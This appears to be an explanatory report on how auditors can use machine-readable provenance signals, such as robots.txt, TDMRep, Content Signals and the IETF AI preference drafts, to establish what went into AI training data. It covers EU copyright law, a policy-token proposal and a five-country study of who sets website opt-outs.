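# Machine-Readable Provenance Signals for Auditing AI Training Data

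## What an audit of training data has to establish

A training-data audit checks whether particular material went into an AI model. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on very large bodies of text and often do not disclose what those contain. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) names three uses for such audits: protecting privacy, protecting copyright, and finding out whether test questions leaked into training. The auditor may be a regulator, a publisher, an academic or a firm the developer hires.

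Some training data carries provenance signals, which are machine-readable marks that state where content came from, who controls it or how others may use it. A website owner can use a file to ask AI crawlers to stay away, and a test developer can plant a unique string in a test. Whether an auditor can rely on such marks depends on how many items carry one and on what happens to the marks between publication and training.

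An audit of training data has to establish whether restricted data, benchmark items or hazardous material entered training. Restricted data is content whose owner has limited its use, for instance with an opt-out, a statement that AI developers should not train on it. Benchmark items are the questions and answers of the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model trained on them can score well from memory, and its score then no longer measures ability. Hazardous material is text that would help someone do serious harm, such as a protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous.

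### From a web page to a model's weights

An article on a small newspaper's site is stored as a page of HTML, the markup language of the web, which also contains menus, adverts and a header of tags that readers do not see. Crawlers are programs that download such pages in bulk. A crawler identifies itself to the server by a user agent, a name that its operator can falsify. A file called robots.txt, at the root of the site, lists which addresses named crawlers may fetch. The crawler need not belong to an AI developer. Many training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by the crawler CCBot, and it supplied most of the pretraining data described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models.

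Software then extracts the headline and paragraphs and discards the markup. It also discards any opt-out in the page's header unless the developer chooses to save it. If the pipeline keeps the web address with the text, that address may be the only way to trace the text back to the newspaper.

The next stage, filtering, removes most documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives counts for a Portuguese dataset built from 71 collections of the web archive Arquivo.pt. A first screening of addresses left 3.44 billion documents. Text extraction reduced these to 1.65 billion, simple quality rules to 731 million, and deduplication to 148 million, about 4% of the 3.44 billion. The Olmo 3 developers removed 76% of their pool with rules against features such as very short or very long text and heavy internal repetition. A filter for English removed another 2.5%. So the newspaper's article may well be removed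 after a crawler has fetched it.

The newspaper article's wording may still survive, because deduplication removes copies and keeps one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that first finds exact copies by a hash, a short fingerprint of the content. It then finds likely near-copies by comparing compact signatures of overlapping word sequences, and checks most of those by counting the edits that separate one text from the other. If another site had copied the article, such a pipeline might keep the copy and drop the original, along with the address that led to the newspaper's opt-out. Beam's developers also removed overlaps with designated evaluation sets, a separate step known as decontamination, which protects only those sets.

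What remains is the corpus, the collected and filtered data on which the developer trains the model. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), which can be written w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce the loss:

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

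The loss is small when the model predicts the text well. The model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on. At most, they make a training article's wording somewhat more probable than comparable text from outside the corpus, and sometimes they let the model recite passages. Many developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected set, so a claim that a model was "trained on" a document needs to specify the stage. Niu and colleagues define membership in the training data separately for each stage.

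### Four claims that need separate evidence

Disputes over training data often conflate four claims: that a crawler fetched an item, that the corpus contained it, that the developer trained on it, and that a rule forbade the use. Training on an item implies that the corpus contained it, but few of the other inferences are safe. Crawlers often fetch items that are left out of the corpus, as the filtering counts show. A developer can also obtain a newspaper's article by downloading Common Crawl or a ready-made dataset, in which case the newspaper's server log will have no record of that developer. An item can also be in a dataset but not be used for training. The Pile, a public text collection, has official validation and test portions, and the developers of the Pythia models trained them on the rest. Niu and colleagues therefore treat the 4,841 scientific papers in those two portions as non-members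 for the Pythia models.

The distinction has already mattered in court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, alleged that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the portals' articles and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages live when a user asks about the news, so an answer that draws on an article does not prove that the model was trained on it. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice on the case, found nothing to support the assumption that Gemini's models had been trained on the articles, but presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer queries. He therefore called the training questions hypothetical, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*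 (2026). He added that training is generally lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of content. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Opt-outs get their legal force from a condition on that exception. Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, as reproduced by the web standards body W3C, withdraws the exception where rightsholders have expressly reserved the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025), requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations.

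A use can still be unlawful when a work carries no mark. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German trade-press article on the opinion, reports that Szpunar puts two limits on the exception. The first is the opt-out, which he accepts can be made through robots.txt. The second is lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and the circumvention of technical protection. A pirated novel would therefore fall outside the exception even if its file carried no opt-out, and an auditor who searched only for opt-outs would miss it.

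Permission matters much less for the other two kinds of material. A leaked test question spoils the score whether or not anyone had forbidden its use. A developer that promised to exclude pathogen protocols but trained on them has broken its own policy, though it may not have infringed anyone's rights. In copyright, however, copying can matter before training begins, and Szpunar examines the stages up to and including training separately from the trained model.

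### Permission, origin and identity

Different provenance signals support different claims. Robots.txt, licence tags and the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) record a permission or a refusal. TDMRep is a format for stating an opt-out in a file, a page header or a meta tag. An auditor can use these signals to argue that a use was forbidden, but needs other evidence that it took place. Content credentials identify a media file's origin. They are signed provenance records that software attaches to the file under the C2PA standard. If a photograph in a corpus has valid credentials, the auditor learns where it came from but still has to find out whether its owner objected to training. A canary string identifies a document. Authors place this unique string in the document so that developers can filter the document out or auditors can recognise the string in a model's output.

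An auditor also needs to know what a signal is attached to. According to Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, robots.txt applies to a site, a robots meta tag to a page, and the X-Robots-Tag, a line in the server's reply, to a single piece of content such as an image. TDMRep can work at all three levels. A site-level file is not copied along with an article taken from the site. To use the file, the auditor has to trace the article back to its address and find the version in place on the day of the crawl, because the owner may have changed the file many times.

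Hutiri and colleagues also point out that page redirects can wipe out a preference the owner stated earlier, and that rights holders do not always control the robots.txt file of the site that shows their work. A freelance photographer, for example, may have no say over a newspaper's file. A notice inside the content can stay with it when it is copied. Hutiri and colleagues cite a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text. This is strong evidence about the dataset, but it does not establish which models trained on those items.

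### What the auditor can see

An auditor may have the corpus, logs and disclosures about it, or only the finished model. Each level of access supports some claims better than others.

| Claim | With the corpus | With logs and disclosures | With only the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler fetched the item | Shows that someone obtained a copy, perhaps from elsewhere | Server and crawler logs can show the visit | No direct evidence |
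| The item was in the corpus | A search can settle it | Depends on how detailed the source list is | Only by inference from signs of training |
| The developer trained on it | Needs a record of which data the training run used | Training records can show it, if they are accurate | Statistical tests give a probability of error, not certainty |
| A rule forbade the use | Addresses and embedded marks lead to the terms | Licence records and archived opt-outs bear on it | No evidence |

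Discussions of auditing usually grade access to the model as black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box (seeing the internals) or grey-box (somewhere in between). These grades can mislead in a data audit, because even an auditor who has all the weights has no list of the data used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training documentation, training-run records and regulatory filings as types of access separate from model weights.

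External researchers often depend on black-box access, while internal teams may see the whole training pipeline (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention an earlier experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In their own experiments, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper model access in measuring a classifier's fairness, but access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. They did not test the detection of training data, so it remains open how far more queries could compensate for an auditor's lack of access to the corpus.

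An auditor who has access only to the model can attempt membership inference, a statistical test that uses the model's behaviour to judge whether a given document was in the training data. Niu and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the document was absent, and the auditor reports it as present only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Failing to reject it does not show that the document was absent. Their method requires the probability that the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, and a set of comparable documents known to be absent from training.

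Good records would spare the auditor much of this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that they cover at least the sources, collection method and licensing restrictions of each part of the corpus, the filtering and deduplication policies, and the dataset versions used in training. In the EU, the AI Office supervises such models for the European Commission. According to the AI Act passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, it checks that providers have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but does not make a "work-by-work assessment" of that data, so anyone who wants to know about a particular article needs another source.

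### How much a search can find

When an auditor searches for marked items, the result depends on three rates:

share of relevant items found = coverage × survival × detection rate

Coverage is the share of relevant items that carry a given signal. Survival is the share of those signals that can still be linked to their item when the auditor looks. The detection rate is the share of surviving signals that the auditor's tool picks up. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of relevant items whose signals the auditor detects. This product doesn't account for false alarms, which need a separate check. Niu and colleagues, for instance, cap the expected share of documents on the auditor's list that don't belong there.

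In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 restricted images, the owners marked 2%, or 200. Half of those marks are still linked to their images, which leaves 100. The tool detects 90% of these, so the audit finds 90 images, or 0.9% of the total. A perfect tool would find only 100. If the owners had marked 20% of the images, the same tool would have found 900.

Ninety hits are good evidence that restricted images were in the corpus. A search without hits is much harder to interpret. If the three rates are known and the marks are scattered at random, the chance of finding none of N restricted images is 0.991 to the power N, which is about 40% for 100 images and falls to 5% only at around 330. An empty result would therefore rule out 10,000 restricted images but not 100. At the same rates, a search for five hazardous documents would miss all of them 96% of the time.

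In practice, marks are not distributed at random. A developer might remove every image with a readable mark and train on the rest. In the example, 9,800 unmarked restricted images would stay in the corpus, and the search would find none of them, however good the tool was. The auditor therefore needs to know the coverage among items that reached the corpus. A survey of the open web does not measure this, because it counts marks before the developer has filtered anything out.

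## How websites state an opt-out from AI training

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 to let website owners keep crawlers out of parts of their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309. Owners now also use the file to refuse AI training, although its rules cover fetching pages rather than training on them, and several newer formats are meant to state the refusal directly. An auditor who finds one of these signals on a page needs to know what it meant on the day of the crawl and which developers had agreed to read it.

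### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more lines that name a user agent, followed by rules that allow or disallow paths. This short file blocks one AI crawler and admits a search engine:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/published/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

OpenAI collects training data with the crawler GPTBot, and Google collects pages for Google Search with Googlebot. A crawler follows only the group with its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, it may fetch everything. In this example, GPTBot is therefore not allowed to fetch any pages. Googlebot may fetch the pages under /private/ because it has its own group, so the last group does not apply to it.

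Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, regardless of the order of the lines. The address /drafts/published/report.html matches both of Googlebot's rules. The first path has 8 characters and the second has 18, so Googlebot may fetch the page. If an Allow and a Disallow rule have the same path, the Allow rule applies (Illyes and Thomson, 2025, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*). A crawler may fetch any path that matches no rule.

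A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so it can miss a rule the owner added during that time. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch the whole site if the server reports that no robots.txt exists, but must stay away entirely if the server fails while sending the file. If an archive has no copy of the file for a given day, an auditor can't tell from the archive which of the two happened.

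### Why a rule about fetching does not settle use

The example has no group for Common Crawl's CCBot, so the asterisk group applies to it and it may copy the site's articles. OpenAI could then take them from Common Crawl's archive. The file doesn't cover what anyone may do with copies that others made. It also doesn't show why an owner blocks a crawler, and some owners block AI crawlers to save the cost of serving them.

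The opposite problem arises with a crawler that the owner admits, because Google can put a page that Googlebot fetched to several uses. An owner who blocks Googlebot to prevent training also stops Google from crawling the site for Google Search. Google therefore offers a second name, Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own. Googlebot fetches the page, and Google checks the Google-Extended group to see how else it may use the page. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that this one switch covers both training future Gemini models and grounding, which means supplying web content to a model while it answers a question. Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training but allow grounding. A Google-Extended rule thus uses the syntax of a fetching rule to state how a page may be used, and it applies only to Google.

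### Formats that address use

Five other formats state what others may do with content after fetching it. W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group* designed TDMRep around the opt-out in the EU copyright directive. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, introduced Content Signals in 2025. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the noai tags in 2022, and Spawning, which builds consent tools for artists, followed with ai.txt in 2023. In 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which links content to licence terms that software can read.

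| Format | Where it sits | What it can express | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | The server's reply, a file at a fixed address on the site, or the page's own metadata | Whether the owner reserves text and data mining rights, whom to contact, and what licences exist | No reservation by this route |
| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | Yes or no to search, to AI input such as grounding, and to training | Neither permission nor refusal |
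| noai, noimageai | A robots meta tag in the page, or the X-Robots-Tag in the server's reply | A refusal of AI use for the page or its images | No statement |
| ai.txt | A file at the root of the site | Permission or refusal by type of media, such as images or text | No statement |
| RSL | A licence link in robots.txt, the server's reply, the page or a news feed | Permitted and prohibited uses, with conditions such as payment or attribution | No licence offer by this route |

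None of these absences amounts to consent, because the owner may have used another format. The refusals also differ in breadth. A TDMRep reservation covers automated analysis in general, while a Content Signals line can refuse training but allow search. The noai tags are hard to apply because they name a technology without specifying a purpose. Search engines use AI at many stages of their work, so a literal reading of noai would forbid them to rank the page. The IETF cites this use of AI in explaining why its own group lets publishers state preferences about purposes rather than tools.

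The ai.txt format also differs in timing. Software reads it when downloading a media file, which can be long after a crawler recorded the file's address. This suits image datasets that consist of links, because an owner can still refuse after the dataset is released. The relevant date for an auditor is the download date, which may differ between developers who use the same dataset.

A developer's software may also ignore a signal. Crawlers skip lines in robots.txt that they do not recognise, and Search Engine Roundtable reports that John Mueller of Google's search team said Google does not yet act on Content Signals. If a site used Content Signals to refuse training and Google trained on its articles, the auditor could show that the owner had refused, but would need other evidence to show that Google had broken a commitment.

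### The IETF's AI Preferences drafts

A common vocabulary would remove some of this confusion. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group to develop one nearly two years ago, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The group has adopted two drafts, neither of which is a standard yet. One defines the categories of use, and the other specifies how to attach preferences to web content.

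The September 2026 version of the first draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories:

- AI training is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
- AI use is the feeding of content to a generative model when the user did not directly provide it.
- Search is the selection of content in order to direct users to where it is. Results must link to the original location, and summaries do not count as search.

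The draft classifies the owner's preference for each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If the owner states no preference, it counts as unknown, and the draft does not specify what a developer should do in that case. Keller and Thomson warn at the start that the text does not reflect the group's consensus.

The search category overrides the other two. An owner who refuses training but allows search has still allowed a search company to train models on the page, as long as the models and their outputs serve only search. An auditor who finds the page in a ranking model's training data has therefore not found a violation. The draft's definition of training also excludes models used only for non-generative tasks.

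The definition has changed within a year. The December 2025 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) applied the category to training or fine-tuning a foundation model, which it described as a large model with a wide range of uses. Both versions label the category `train-ai`. A large model trained only to classify text could fall under the older definition but not the newer one, so an auditor who cites `train-ai=n` should also cite the version.

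Illyes and Thomson's draft covers the attachment. It adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt and an equivalent header to the server's reply, so that an owner can write:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The Allow line lets every crawler fetch pages, but the last line states the owner's preference that crawlers not train on what they fetch. The copy of robots.txt in force when a crawler fetches a page determines the preference for that page. If the owner adds a refusal later, it applies only after the crawler has fetched both the new file and the page again.

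Under the draft, usage preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch, so a page under a Disallow rule has no stated preference about training. If a copy of that page reaches a corpus by another route, the auditor has less to cite than if the owner had allowed crawling but refused training. Small errors can also void a preference. Labels are case-sensitive, and under the vocabulary draft's rules a capital letter in a label makes the whole statement unreadable, so a refusal becomes "unknown".

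One passage in the vocabulary draft would require a developer who distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to the training data, or to indicate which uses of the model are consistent with them. This would help auditors directly. The group has not decided whether to keep the passage.

Progress has been slow. The attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026, and the working group's document list, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gave August 2026 as the target for both drafts. In September the vocabulary draft still carried its warning about consensus. Cooper reports that the group has nearly agreed on training and search but still disputes the category for AI use outside training.

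### The training token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal of his own. As Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, describes it, a site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group and puts a "policy token" where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

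```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The token begins with two underscores. This group opts the whole site out of AI training except the press kit, for which it states a preference in favour. Crawlers choose between the two lines using the usual longest-match rule. The proposal adds no new kind of line, so many existing crawlers can already parse it. Cooper considers this its main advantage over the working group's draft.

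Two of its rules might surprise a reader of robots.txt. First, an asterisk group never matches the token, so a site that uses one to disallow everything to all crawlers has still stated no preference about training. A file without a group for the token also states no preference, and Sasson notes that no robots.txt file had such a group when the draft appeared. Second, the token doesn't restrict fetching. A training crawler that respects it may still request the page, so a visit in the server's log doesn't show that the developer ignored it.

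Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one has no formal standing at the IETF. It relies on the working group's definition of training, whose wording is not final. Cooper argues that support from the largest companies could make it the usual method anyway, but criticises the lack of a matching preference for search. The companies' plans differ:

| Company | Start | Announced treatment |
|---|---|---|
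| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Applies the token to training; a tag or header on a single page overrides it there |
| Google | Early 2027 | Treats a refusal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site names Google-Extended explicitly |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its current robots.txt policy; has not explained which rule prevails if the token and a GPTBot rule conflict |
| Anthropic | No date | Has begun to implement support |

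Sasson writes that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October, while Cooper counts it among the four supporters. The accounts seem to differ because Anthropic's support was expressed without a formal announcement. Rijo reports that Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft".

*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Mueller's announcement that Google plans to interpret the token as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended. Google-Extended also governs grounding, so a site that refuses only training will drop out of Gemini's grounded answers too, unless it explicitly allows Google-Extended. Microsoft separates the two choices, so a publisher can keep its articles out of training and still let the Copilot assistant cite them, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From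 AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

Microsoft will also stop treating the older NoArchive and NoCache tags, which sites have used to limit its training and grounding, as limits on those uses from 1 March 2027. Sasson warns that during the transition, once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on all the site's pages. Microsoft could therefore have stopped honoring a NoArchive tag on an archived page from one week to the next because the owner had changed a different page.

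### What counts as machine-readable in the EU

Under EU law, the format of an opt-out can determine whether it has any effect. In Germany, an opt-out for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg applied that condition in December 2025. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a German association that compiled a dataset of links to billions of captioned images. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's site to check it against its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs, but the prohibition was written in ordinary English.

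The court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can recognise and process it automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that the technology available in 2021 could do this with a sentence in the agency's terms. A lower court had suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might be enough. Because the appeal court considered the technology available at the time of copying, its ruling does not settle whether ordinary language is enough for copies made today, when language models can easily read such terms. An auditor should therefore record plain-language notices and their dates.

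The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about formats. It is voluntary, and Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are technically sound and widely used by rightsholders. These commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs or that others run on its behalf, but they don't appear to cover datasets that it downloads ready-made.

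Google says the new token is consistent with the Code, which it says recognises robots.txt as a primary method. This is plausible because the token follows the syntax of RFC 9309. But RFC 9309 governs fetching, and a crawler can fully comply with it while its operator ignores a group that names no crawler. It is therefore debatable whether the existing commitment covers the token.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation to clarify which other protocols count, and it planned to publish a list of generally agreed ones. The consultation closed in January 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. In the long passage that Schwartz quotes from its October announcement, Google appeals to the Code's treatment of robots.txt and mentions no list, but this is weak evidence that none existed. If TDMRep, for example, were on the list, an auditor could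 hold a signatory to it without first showing that the protocol was widely used.

### A conflict between two signals

Suppose that a newspaper has this robots.txt file in April 2027, and that Google and Microsoft have begun to support the token as planned:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

The first group prohibits training by anyone. The second permits Google to use the site for both training and grounding. This may be deliberate, since the newspaper may want links from Gemini's answers, which Google offers only to sites that also permit training. Sasson suggests that sites that value those answers add an explicit Google-Extended rule.

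An auditor now finds one of the newspaper's articles in Google's corpus, with a record that Googlebot fetched it that month. Under Google's announced rule, the explicit Google-Extended group prevails, so Google has kept to its policy. Keller and Thomson's draft has the opposite default, under which any refusal outweighs any permission, but that default applies only where nothing else resolves the conflict, and Google's published rule arguably does. The auditor could report that the file contained a general refusal and a specific permission for Google, and that Google followed the permission. To find that Google had overridden a valid reservation, the auditor would need more evidence, beginning with what the newspaper intended by the second group.

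If the same article were in Microsoft's corpus, the permission for Google would be irrelevant and the refusal would apply. The auditor would still have to check the article's page for a tag that allowed training, since Microsoft lets such a tag override the file. A licence could also explain the article's presence, because a contract between the newspaper and Microsoft would normally override the public signal. If there were no such tag or licence, the auditor would have good evidence that Microsoft had not done what it announced.

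The date of the crawl matters as much as the wording of the file. If Microsoft's crawler had fetched the article in January 2027, the same file would have recorded the newspaper's refusal, but Microsoft would not yet have promised to honour it. The auditor could report only that the newspaper had refused. The refusal's effect as a reservation under EU law would depend on whether a court accepted a draft format only two or three months old as machine-readable.

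## How many websites carry an opt-out, and who set it

Most websites carry no opt-out. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found a refusal of AI training on 45,837 of them, or 1.33%. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda also traced who had written each refusal. In many cases it was the company whose software runs the site, and the site's owner may never have seen the setting.

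### What the study counted

For each country, Lawenda took every domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026. Coverage ranged from 13.4% of registered domains in Germany to 31.0% in Poland, where older crawls and links supplied extra domains. A program then fetched each site's robots.txt, the headers and tags of its home page, and any TDMRep or ai.txt file.

A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt closed the whole site to a named generative AI crawler. It also counted if it carried a Content Signals line against training, a noai tag, a TDMRep reservation or a plain-language refusal in one of the files. A robots.txt that closes the site to every crawler did not count, because it mentions no AI use. Including such files would raise the range to 1.19–4.03%.

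A language model labelled 300 of the sites without access to the program's results, and its label differed from the program's on one site. A separate search for missed opt-outs left open the possibility that the program may have missed them on as many as 0.41% of sites, which would put the overall rate at about 1.7%.

In every country, robots.txt rules for named crawlers and Content Signals made up more than 93% of the opt-outs. TDMRep was the main format in at most 1.73%, so an auditor who searched only for TDMRep would find very few opt-outs. Of the sites that refuse crawlers by name, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) name only one company's crawlers, so an audit of one developer has to start from a lower opt-out rate than the overall one.

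### Who wrote the file

Shop platforms, website builders and hosting companies often generate robots.txt from a template, which leaves recognisable traces in the file. Lawenda used these traces to sort the opt-outs into four groups:

- A vendor default comes from a template that includes the opt-out unless the owner changes it.
- A vendor option comes from a template that includes the opt-out only if the owner switches it on.
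- A shared file matches no known template but is identical, byte for byte, on at least two sites that opt out. This suggests a plugin or a copied list.
- An individual file is any other file with an opt-out.

Vendor defaults account for 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries, where individual files are the largest group at 42% to 58%. These figures overstate how many owners wrote a refusal themselves, because a check suggested that software had generated 43% of the individual files.

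The four vendors below show how much the initial setting matters.

| Vendor | Initial setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | On | 60.3% to 67.0% in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off | 0.19% |

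Cloudflare's documentation confirms that customers have to turn on its setting, and Cloudflare then adds rules against known AI crawlers. The vendors serve different customers, so the table does not isolate the effect of the default. But customers' views could explain a gap this large only if online merchants were far more opposed to AI training than other site owners.

### The Shoptet release

Shoptet's shops offer something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Lawenda identified them by the paths of their shopping carts and product filters in robots.txt, so that shops without an opt-out would be included too. Most of the shops carried this line:

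```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Common Crawl held older copies of the file for a sample of 25 shops. For 23 of them, the line was missing from a copy made between 7 and 18 August 2026 but present in one made between 4 and 17 September. The timing fits a single release by the platform, since thousands of merchants are unlikely to have made the same choice within a few weeks.

Shoptet's help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. By default, the platform allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset, which produces exactly the line above. A trial shop opened on 5 November had the same preselected values. About 1% of shops carry a line that permits all uses. It is unclear why the remaining shops, more than a third of those in the Czech Republic, have no line.

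This template produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, both close to Germany's 0.70%. Controlling for each site's platform shrinks the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. The high Czech rate is thus mostly a result of Shoptet's market share and is not evidence that Czech owners object more.

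### What a default says about the owner

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent". It is an open question whether a preselected setting counts as an express reservation under EU law.

There is a case for counting the platform's opt-out, since the merchant chose the platform and can change the setting. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the picture agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency acted as a licensee under a contract. The case for a shop platform is arguably weaker, because it mainly hosts what the merchant uploads. The merchant may not know about the setting, may want AI models to learn about the shop's products, and may not hold the rights to the product photographs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in Kneschke's case for September 2026 but had not ruled by October.

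Defaults can also permit training. The website builder Springnest ticks search, AI answers and AI training for every existing and new site, according to its help page *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*. When an owner saves the form, Springnest writes the choices into the site's file. An explicit permission on such a site could therefore come from an owner who saved the form without changing the defaults.

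A missing opt-out is also poor evidence of what the owner wants. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. The survey recruited artists through professional networks and social media groups, so it may have attracted people with strong views about AI.

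Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on a few hosting services. Carbonmade blocked two AI crawlers by default, so all its artists' sites carried a refusal. On Squarespace, 17% of the artists' sites carried one, compared with 0.19% of Squarespace sites in the five-country study. Artists apparently have stronger reasons than most site owners to look for the opt-out setting. None of the sites on the other six leading services refused AI crawlers in robots.txt, and most of those services gave artists no way to do so. Across all eight services, weighted by the number of sites on each, only about 8% of the artists' sites carried a refusal.

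An auditor should therefore report vendor defaults separately from other opt-outs, as Lawenda recommends to the authorities that monitor opt-outs. A line from Shoptet's template is good evidence that the site carried a machine-readable refusal on the day of the crawl, but weak evidence that the merchant objected to training.

### Sites missing from Common Crawl's records

A list drawn from Common Crawl leaves out many of the sites that refuse its crawler. To measure the effect, Lawenda randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the full list of 493,505 registered domains that Slovakia's domain registry publishes. The sample contained 7,787 reachable sites.

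| Slovak sites in the sample | Reachable sites | Sites that opt out | Opt-out rate | Share that block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the Common Crawl list | 2,010 | 59 | 2.94% | 0.35% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 276 | 4.78% | 2.75% |
| All | 7,787 | 335 | 4.30% | 2.1% |

A survey of the listed sites alone would have put the rate at 2.94% instead of 4.30%, which is about a third too low. CCBot follows robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely enters the archive or any list made from the archive. Without the opt-outs that name CCBot, the rates are 2.59% for listed sites and 2.03% for unlisted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

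The missing sites also skew the estimate of who sets opt-outs. Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites with that file were missing from the list. Vendor defaults made up 71% of opt-outs on the full Slovak list but 30% in the random sample, where individual files were the largest group. The rates for the other four countries are probably too low as well, but their registries don't publish the lists needed to measure by how much.

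The right figure for an auditor depends on how the developer collected its corpus. If the developer used the same Common Crawl releases, the sites that blocked CCBot are mostly missing from its corpus too, so 2.94% is a reasonable estimate of the share of its Slovak sites with an opt-out. If the developer used its own crawler, 4.30% is a better starting point.

For older releases, owners may have blocked CCBot after it copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text taken from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred CCBot from those pages. An auditor who checked only the current robots.txt files would wrongly conclude that the owners had refused before the crawl.

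### Large sites and news publishers

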